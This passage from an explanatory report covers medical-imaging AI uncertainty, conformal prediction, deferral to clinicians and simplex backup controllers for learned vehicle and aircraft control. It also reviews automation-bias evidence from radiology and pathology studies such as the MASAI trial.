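| Entropy of one model's prediction | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Small size of the outlined structure | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For the 3D network, disagreement was the best warning of failure, followed by the size of the structure and then the model's own uncertainty. Disagreement also worked well among structures of similar size. A clinician who reviewed only the 20% of structures with the most disagreement would see 75% of the 2.5D network's failures and 81% of the 3D network's.

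These figures exclude structures that the networks missed completely (75 for one design and 88 for the other), because there was no outline to score. Hémon and colleagues also did not validate the method on the lower-quality scans that radiotherapy machines take on the day of treatment, where a warning would be especially useful. Zenk and colleagues prefer AURC to AUROC because AUROC does not reflect how often the model fails, so a poor model with many obvious failures can score higher than a good model with a few subtle ones.

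### Are the models really a deep ensemble?

Hémon and colleagues' five models came from cross-validation, in which a developer divides the data into five parts, or folds, and trains five models, each on a different four folds, with the remaining one kept for testing. Reusing those models as an ensemble requires no extra training. Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, found that seven of 14 segmentation papers had described such fold ensembles as deep ensembles, although the members of a true deep ensemble all train on the full dataset. Members of a fold ensemble may disagree about a rare structure simply because one of them saw fewer examples of it.

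Kirscher and colleagues compared five-member ensembles of both kinds on prostate-region MRI scans, abdominal CT scans and photographs of the retina. Their Dice scores differed by at most 0.006. The true deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets. On the retinal photographs, for example, their calibration error was 0.179, compared with 0.199 for the fold ensembles. Their AURC was also slightly lower, by 0.002 to 0.004. Under distribution shift, neither kind was consistently better. On two datasets, disagreement within the fold ensembles corresponded more closely to disagreement between human experts. These results support retraining on the full data when a hospital needs well-calibrated confidence, but suggest that doing so would only slightly improve decisions about which scans to refer.

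### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. The developer chooses α, the largest acceptable chance of leaving it out, and takes *n* labelled cases that the model did not train on. Each case gets a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. Let *q* be the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new case, the set includes every possible answer that would score *q* or less. Then

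P(the set includes the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 labelled cases and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If the new case comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples and any data distribution. It holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets.

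A system can use these sets to abstain whenever more than one answer remains, but the 90% figure does not then apply to the cases it answers. On a yes-or-no question, a set with both answers always contains the right one. If half the cases get both answers and the other half get one, all the errors are in the second half, where the error rate may be as high as 20%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the labelled cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new scanner breaks this assumption. In the St. Gallen study, the software's cutoff caught about 90% of cancers on Siemens images. A conformal rule built from those cancers with a 90% target would have used a similar cutoff for including "cancer" in the set, and would have left it out for about a third of the cancers on Philips images. To restore the guarantee, the hospital would need enough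 confirmed cancers from the Philips machine, but two years of screening there had produced only 35.

### Deferring to a clinician

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that Dutch researchers tested abstention on past mammograms from 15,522 women in Utrecht. They divided 41,469 examinations into two halves, one for choosing thresholds and the other for testing. The software decided alone when it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. It was certain in 38% of examinations, where its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.87 in the others. The combined system would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, against 6.7 for the radiologists alone. The recall rates were also nearly equal, at 23.6 and 23.9 per 1,000.

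Of the cancers that the radiologists had found, the software would have missed only one by being wrongly certain that the mammogram was normal. The first radiologist had also judged that mammogram normal, and the woman was recalled only after the second disagreed. Both halves of the data came from the same screening unit, so the study did not test whether the software would detect its own errors on images from an unfamiliar machine.

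Some screening trials use the model's risk estimate to decide which cases a person reads, without a separate estimate of uncertainty. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a prospective study in which radiologists skipped the two-thirds of mammograms that the software rated low-risk. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much. Skipping mammograms cannot raise detection, so the gain presumably came from how radiologists read the remaining third.

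All of these rules consider only the model. A case that the model is uncertain about may be just as hard for the clinician, and then deferring it gains little. Learned deferral tries to account for this by training a second model, the rejector, to predict whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right. Most research has used simulated clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real readings of 324 chest X-rays by up to ten radiologists, with and without AI assistance. Because different radiologists had read different images, the study pooled their judgements into one average reader.

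Their rejector could accept the AI's answer or refer the case to the radiologist, with or without the AI's findings. The researchers compared this three-way choice with the usual choice between the AI and an unassisted radiologist.

| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Two-way deferral | Three-way deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
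| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the dataset with real assisted readings, three-way deferral sent 38.2% of cases to a radiologist, and two-way deferral brought no gain. One of the best-performing rejectors received only the name of the condition, and adding image features did not improve its accuracy. It had learned which reader to choose for each condition, so its success is not evidence that a system can recognise a difficult image.

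The gains on the other two datasets are weaker evidence because Sun and colleagues simulated the AI by changing correct answers at random, with a probability that depended on the condition. Among images of the same condition, the simulated AI's errors were therefore independent of the radiologist's. Real models may miss the same faint signs that radiologists miss.

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) trained systems to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in 101,442 retinal photographs. They compared two learned deferral methods with five that deferred whenever uncertainty passed a threshold. Deferral should raise accuracy on the remaining images, but with the learned methods accuracy began to fall once they deferred more than about 15% of images in one case and 40% in the other. One learned method mostly deferred images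 of eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. On images with artificial noise, it tended to defer the ones it would have classified correctly.

Three of the five threshold methods behaved as intended on ordinary images, and the best of them also worked on noisy ones. But they were hard to adjust, because a small change in the threshold sometimes made a system defer every image, which could overload the staff in a clinic. On photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, no system classified well enough for Wundram and Baumgartner to test deferral.

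Clinicians' performance can change too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulated a radiologist who tires during the day and partly recovers after a break. An ordinary learned system deferred to the radiologist at an almost constant rate because it had no information about the time of day.

### Who gets fewer correct answers?

The Dutch software was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so they would have benefited less from faster automated reading, but two radiologists would have read their scans more often. Predictions tend to be more uncertain for groups with few examples in the training data, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains, and abstention can then widen existing gaps. Developers who use conformal prediction can check for this by comparing the size of the answer sets between groups, as *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*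 did by sex and race.

Abstaining can also widen the gaps in accuracy between groups in the data. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models on five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five. In a language task, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy, but from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. In photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the lowest group fell as the model abstained more.

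Abstaining when confidence is low can raise accuracy in one group and lower it in another. An answer's margin is the model's confidence in it, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong, so abstaining removes the answers with margins closest to zero. Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In a group whose average margin is 1, the model is right 84% of the time, and dropping every answer with a confidence below 1 raises this to 96%. In a group whose average margin is −0.3, the same rule lowers accuracy from 38% to 29%, because most of the remaining answers are confident errors.

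Such errors often come from misleading cues. One of the X-ray models was meant to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then does worst on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not yet have a diagnosis. Abstaining more often sometimes raised and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in this dataset.

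*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found a similar trade-off in income data. Abstaining on uncertain cases improved overall performance, but the share of higher-income people the system misclassified differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups. The gap was largest between white men and Black women.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group when they first trained models to be about equally accurate across groups. This method requires group labels in the training data, so a developer has to know beforehand that chest tubes matter.

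## Can a simple backup controller keep a learned one safe?

A system that reads scans can pass a doubtful case to a doctor, but a car travelling at 10 m/s needs something else to take over at once. In a simplex architecture, that is a second controller simple enough for engineers to verify. This arrangement can keep a system out of danger even when its learned controller is badly trained, but only if engineers can describe the danger in equations and the monitor that triggers the switch can detect it without the learned model.

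### When to hand over

Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. The safe controller does much less, and may only be able to stop the machine. Many times a second, the monitor checks the machine's state to see whether the safe controller could still prevent an accident if it took over now. Without having to judge whether the high-performance controller's commands are good, the monitor hands control to the safe controller while it can still prevent an accident.

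For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the rule needs one formula. If the car has speed *v*, its brakes can slow it by *a*, and a delay *t* passes before they act, it needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, the car covers 5 m before the brakes act and another 10 m before it stops, so the monitor must act by the time the obstacle is 15 m away. The last column below gives the impact speed if the monitor acts at 15 m when it should have acted earlier.

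| Speed | Braking | Delay | Monitor must act at | Impact speed if it acts at 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 15 m | 0 |
| 10 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 17.5 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 1 s | 20 m | 7.1 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 50 m | 18.7 m/s |

### What the proof covers

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the machine out of danger. By definition, the safe controller never takes the machine out of this region. At each step, the monitor predicts where the network's next command would lead. If the result is inside the region, the network keeps control. Otherwise, the safe controller acts. Either way, the next state is inside the region, so a machine that starts in the region never leaves it.

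The proof holds whatever commands the network issues, even random ones, as long as the model of the machine's dynamics is correct, the switch to the backup controller happens in time and the sensor readings are accurate. The second and third rows of the table show what happens when the model is wrong (for instance, because the road is wet) or the switch is late (for instance, because the computer is slow).

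The recoverable region of a braking car is easy to calculate. For more complicated machines, engineers have to estimate it, and they try to keep the estimate inside the true region. The monitor therefore sometimes hands over to the safe controller earlier than necessary.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two working examples. The first was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of a motor-driven arm and has to be balanced upright. A small neural network trained in simulation balanced the rod, with a conventional controller as backup. The monitor combined the angles and speeds of the rod and arm into an instability index, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The backup took over at 1 and kept control until the index fell to 0.1. Without this gap, the system might have switched rapidly back and forth. The monitor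 also switched to the backup if the network's output arrived late.

When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network moved it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the backup, which restored its balance. They checked their estimate of the recoverable region by simulating the backup from points along the region's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and it never failed. They acknowledge that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. The proof also requires the monitor to predict the pendulum's next state, but because time and computing power were limited, theirs checked only the current one. One bad command could in principle have taken the pendulum past recovery, though this never happened in their experiments.

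The second machine was a small rover that had to drive about 20 m along a corridor with two turns. It measured distances with laser pulses (LiDAR). As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then limited it to 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The monitor slowed the rover in the bends, and it finished the course without a safety stop.

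These were demonstrations, and Nesti and colleagues did not report how often the monitor intervened needlessly. They made the safety zones at the rover's sides smaller than those in front because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 m wide. They considered the small zones sufficient because the network's design limited its commands to 1 m/s. Part of the protection therefore depends on the network, which the overall design treats as untrustworthy, and the simulated attack removed that speed limit. The rover did not hit a wall, but the test with the larger front zones gives little evidence of how well the side zones would work at higher speeds.

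### When the backup does most of the work

Simulations by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, show that the protection can have drawbacks. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of a planned path to avoid leaving the pavement. The backup steered towards a point on the path 1 m ahead and drove at no more than 0.5 m/s. The researchers ran about 1.2 million simulations on random paths to estimate the backup's recoverable region. They then tested two learned controllers, one of which they had deliberately stopped training early. The table gives the results of 30 runs for each controller on a track with sharp corners.

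| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained network | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Undertrained network with backup | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Fully trained network | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained network with backup | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Faster conventional controller | 0.73 m | 0.95 m/s |

Both networks exceeded the 1 m limit on their own but stayed within it with the backup. However, both protected systems exceeded the maximum of 0.68 m that the analysis had predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the sharp corners, which created situations that the random paths had not included. The systems still stayed within the limit because it was 0.32 m above the predicted maximum. With a limit of 0.7 m, they would have passed the analysis and then failed.

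The learned controllers also contributed very little on this track. The backup alone was just as fast as the fully trained network with a backup, and stayed closer to the path. After each intervention, the backup kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed to settle in the simulations, so it probably did much of the driving. The last controller in the table, which uses a more elaborate version of the backup's method, was almost twice as fast and also stayed within 1 m. On a gently curving track, the protected network was somewhat faster than the backup alone, averaging 0.54 m/s compared with 0.50 m/s.

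A developer should therefore test the backup alone before adding a learned controller. The learned controller is useful only if it outperforms the backup in states from which the backup can still recover.

### When the detector misses the obstacle

In all these tests, the monitor had a reliable measurement of the danger. In the braking example, however, the monitor might get its distances from the same neural network that drives the car. If that network misses a lorry parked ahead and reports the nearest obstacle as 80 m away, the monitor leaves the network in control. The car then hits the lorry at 10 m/s, even if the brakes, the backup and the equations are all sound, because the proof holds only for the distances the network reported. The missed detection is a common-cause failure, since it causes both the driving network and the monitor to fail.

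Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a simplex design for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. They recognise that perception errors carry over into the scene description that the rest of the system uses. They want perception software to report an "unknown" or degraded status when conditions fall outside its assumptions. This would help in fog that the software can recognise, but a network that confidently misses a lorry would not report a problem.

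A more direct solution is to give the monitor its own detector. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which adds a conventional LiDAR detector that groups laser points by their geometry. The detector does not classify objects, but its designers derived a condition under which it is certain to detect one. An obstacle at distance *x* must have a height *y* of at least

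*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The condition also sets a speed limit. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 0.1 m, the detector would be certain to find an obstacle 0.5 m tall from 20 m away. With the brakes and delay of the original example, a car could stop within that distance from at most 11.9 m/s.

Perception Simplex stops the car whenever its detector finds a nearby obstacle that the network has missed, even if the obstacle is in another lane. Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce these false stops by giving the safety layer the network's estimate of where the lanes are. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores those further away. They compared the designs in the CARLA driving simulator, running each one ten times per obstacle position. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording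 the network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time, completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The separate detector prevented every collision. But when the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, Perception Simplex failed to finish nine of ten journeys. The lane information reduced this to three. Neither protected system completed a route with an obstacle in the car's own lane, because the researchers ended a run once the car had stopped. In a separate simulator, they tested a planner that could receive the obstacle's position from the safety layer and look for a way around it. The planner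 completed 29 of 39 runs.

Using the network's lane estimates partly reconnects two components that the design had separated. Bansal and colleagues prove that this does not weaken the guarantee as long as obstacle detection is the only thing that fails. If lane detection fails too, the risk rises. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error causes an accident directly, *f*₂ the chance that an unprotected car has one because of a missed obstacle, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors are present, their model gives these accident probabilities:

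- network alone: *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂
- Perception Simplex: *f*₁
- with lane information: *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

If *f*₁ is 0.1, *f*₂ is 0.9 and *f*₃ is 0.5, these come to 91%, 10% and about 50%. How much this matters depends on how often the two errors occur together. Bansal and colleagues call the two functions independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their test system, one network computes both from the same camera and LiDAR data, so low sun or an unfamiliar type of road could affect both at once.

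The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move. It still holds if a vehicle is driving away, because that leaves more room to stop, but not if a pedestrian steps into the road.

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor can miss a failure that its rules don't cover. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of its budget. With a simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards, the car completed 44% of its 108 missions, the same as with no protection. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised this to 73%.

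### Fighter aircraft

The best real-world evidence comes from a conventional system of the same form, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. Hard turns can make a fighter pilot lose consciousness or become disoriented, and an undamaged aircraft may then fly into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (DefenceTalk, 2012) reports 34 such crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

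The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and came to as the system was levelling the aircraft. A company executive gave the same totals in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

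These numbers come from the manufacturer and include only successes. They do not show how many aircraft crashed despite the system or how often it took control unnecessarily. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type, but this describes its capability, not its record in service. Individual rescues are still strong evidence, since an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up.

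The aircraft also meets the assumptions of the proof unusually well. Engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and the terrain is fixed. According to AFRL, the system relies on satellite positioning and the terrain map, so it does not have to recognise the ground in a camera image. Most importantly, the forces that make a pilot pass out do not disable the computer, so the pilot and the backup rarely fail for the same reason. A wrong position or an error in the map could still cause the system to fail.

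False alarms were a concern from the start. Air Combat Command required the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, so it waits until the last moment and the pilot can override it. Waiting that long would be reckless if engineers were less sure of the aircraft's path or the height of the ground.

### Flight tests with learned controllers

There is much less evidence from aircraft flown by neural networks. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a system meant for both human and AI pilots on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that AI can fly. However, a human flew it in these tests. Over five flights in September 2024, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load the pilot feels in a manoeuvre.

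Instead of switching abruptly, the system mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

Here *h* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how early the system intervenes. If β is 1, the backup contributes 5% of the command at a margin of 3, 90% at a margin of 0.1, and all of it at zero margin. The pilot therefore feels gradually increasing resistance near a limit and can fly close to it for long periods.

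The system passed all 14 tests, and the aircraft stayed between its altitude floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet. The g-force exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g, although no overshoot was possible in the mathematical model. Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. It was harmless here, but it shows that a proof about a simplified model of an aircraft does not hold exactly for the real aircraft.

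Work on learned flight controllers is often still at the simulation stage. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combined a neural network with a conventional controller and a safety filter that limited how far and how fast the control surfaces could move. In simulations of an F-18 recovering from loss of control, the combination gave the best overall results, but the researchers had not yet run it on flight hardware. Singletary and colleagues cite earlier work that used runtime protection for an aircraft with neural-network steering, but only while it taxied. The X-62 tests support the backup and the blending method, but they do not show how often a learned pilot would need them or whether it would behave well when it regained control.

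### The cost of caution

An engineer who is unsure about the road or the brakes can make the monitor act earlier, but it will then interrupt more safe driving. For example, a learned controller might brake gently, at 2.5 m/s², and plan to stop 2 m short of a parked lorry. From 10 m/s, it starts to brake 22 m away. The original monitor, which acts at 15 m from that speed, never intervenes. If the engineer instead assumes braking of only 4 m/s² and a delay of 1 s, the monitor acts at 22.5 m, half a metre before the controller would start to brake, and turns every gentle stop of this kind into an emergency stop.

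Better information can reduce unnecessary interventions without reducing safety. A sensor that measures road grip would let the monitor use the cautious figures only when the road is wet, just as lane positions let Bansal and colleagues' system avoid many unnecessary stops. However, the guarantee then also depends on each new source of information.

Unnecessary interventions matter less when the fallback is safe and causes little disruption. The rover can stand still in its corridor, and an F-16 that pulls up too early usually loses only a few seconds, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit. For many other uses of machine learning, engineers could not build the backup at all. No simple, verified program can take over a difficult diagnosis, and no equation gives the last moment at which a wrong one can still be corrected. Hospitals usually rely on a doctor instead, whose reliability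 is much harder to prove than that of a brake.

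## How well do human reviewers catch a model's errors?

A doctor who sees a model's output before judging the case is not an independent check, because the model's mistake can lead the doctor to make one too. In experiments, radiologists and pathologists caught some of a model's errors but missed others in cases they had judged correctly without it. Screening with a model can still improve results, because a good model is right much more often than it is wrong.

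AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham experiment in which ten readers examined 60 cases on their own, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. On those, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. At those rates, if a tool missed 10% of cancers, the tool and the reader would both miss 2.9% of all cancers if the reader worked without seeing the tool's marks, and 6.1% if the reader saw them.

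Wrong marks did less harm than missing ones. In the 14 cases where the tool had marked healthy tissue, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can check a spot the tool has marked, but nothing prompts them to check one it has missed. The researchers chose cases with many tool errors, and everyone read unaided first, so these figures cannot be used to predict the effect in a clinic.

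### Two people reading separately

Reviewers also influence each other. In English breast screening, the second reader can see the first one's decision at some centres but not at others. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using data on 1,119,191 women. Among women attending their first screening, second readers were more likely to agree with a decision to recall if they could see it, agreeing 74.7% of the time compared with 69.8% if they could not. Seeing the decision made little difference when the first reader did not want to recall the woman, as the second reader wanted to recall her in about 2.3% of cases under either arrangement.

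This copying prevents the third reading or group discussion that normally follows a disagreement. But the study found no clear difference in cancer detection, which was 0.88% with separate reading and 0.86% without. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer with separate reading and 20.6% without. Differences between centres may explain part of this. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader could not see their decisions, although hiding those decisions could not have affected the first readers directly.

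Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study with a larger difference. Sensitivity was 83% with separate reading and 76% without it, but separate reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The Dutch programme did not send disagreements to a third reader.

De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 Scottish cases in which the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. Agreement had no measurable link with cancer detection, but the records did not show which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

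Reviewers may defer to software much as they defer to human experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy about equally in both cases.

### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test of AI-supported screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and analysed all but 19. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software first rated the risk of each examination. One radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations,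 and two read the high-risk ones (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years after the last one.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
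|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers detected at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload was also 44.2% lower with AI.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning that it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by no more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin would allow up to about 2.11 with AI. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore supports the claim that the hospitals could cut reading work by almost half without raising the interval cancer rate by more than 20%.

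The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, so the result does not prove that AI lowers the rate. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), by an expert panel, correctly notes that the 12% fall was not statistically significant, although the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez treats it as a real improvement in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

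The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but sensitivity can rise without a fall in interval cancers, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates in the table correspond to about 75 more cancers found with AI, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have appeared at a later screening round, and others might never have caused symptoms. Finding and treating cancers that would never have caused symptoms is overdiagnosis, which, as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer. The trial's senior author, Kristina Lång, told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for mortality.

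The trial also compared two complete screening procedures, so it does not show how often radiologists caught the software's errors. When the software rated a cancer as low-risk, one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two, probably with no mark from the software as a guide. Any harm from this was too small to push the interval cancer rate above the limit. The result comes from one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and Miranda Gómez describes the radiologists as having moderate to high experience.

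### Deliberately wrong suggestions

An earlier experiment tested the effect of wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast-imaging findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

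| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence of automation bias, but it does not show how much wrong advice reduces accuracy. Each gap is measured against correctly advised cases, so part of it may be the benefit of good advice. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggested categories that were too high, which would lead to unnecessary tests.

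The study did not use a real AI system, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. The 30% error rate was far higher than that of software in clinical use, which could have distorted the result in either direction. For example, a reader who almost never sees an error has less reason to look for one.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a later study that included readings without AI, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI had reported an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI. Experience may protect less than these percentages suggest, since each represents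 only 30 readings and experience did not fully protect the senior radiologists in the mammography experiment.

### Why both results can be true

MASAI measured a whole workflow with a tool that is mostly correct, while Dratsch and colleagues measured readers' performance separately on the cases where the tool was wrong. A tool can make readers much worse on those cases and still improve their performance overall.

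Suppose that a radiologist working alone finds 75% of cancers. With software, the radiologist finds 88% of the cancers the software marks but only 40% of those it misses. The table applies these assumed rates to the two software sensitivities measured in St. Gallen.

| Machine | Cancers the software marks | Radiologist alone finds | Radiologist with software finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5% | 75% | 83.4% |
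| Philips | 65.7% | 75% | 71.5% |

On the Siemens machine, the software helps with many cancers and misleads the radiologist on a few. On the Philips machine, the same radiologist would find more cancers without it. In this example, the software helps overall only if its sensitivity is above about 73%. A hospital that has seen good trial results can therefore lose the benefit when it buys a new scanner, even if its radiologists work as before.

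### Pathologists and a cancer model

In a French study, AI assistance led to both gains and induced errors in the same group of pathologists. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists to diagnose 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, with and without AI. They did the two rounds in random order, at least two weeks apart. The model gave a diagnosis, a confidence score and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it.

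With AI, the eight pathologists' sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8%. They missed cancer in about 54 of 312 readings of cancer slides when working alone and in about 35 with AI. The model missed the cancer on six slides, and the pathologists also missed it in 19 of their 48 readings of those slides, so they caught the model's misses about 60% of the time.

In five of the 19, the same pathologist had found the cancer without AI. Some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with AI, since pathologists sometimes change their minds when they see a slide again. The study had no repeat readings without AI to show how often this happens. The model had given all six wrong answers a low confidence score, but the less experienced pathologists followed them anyway.

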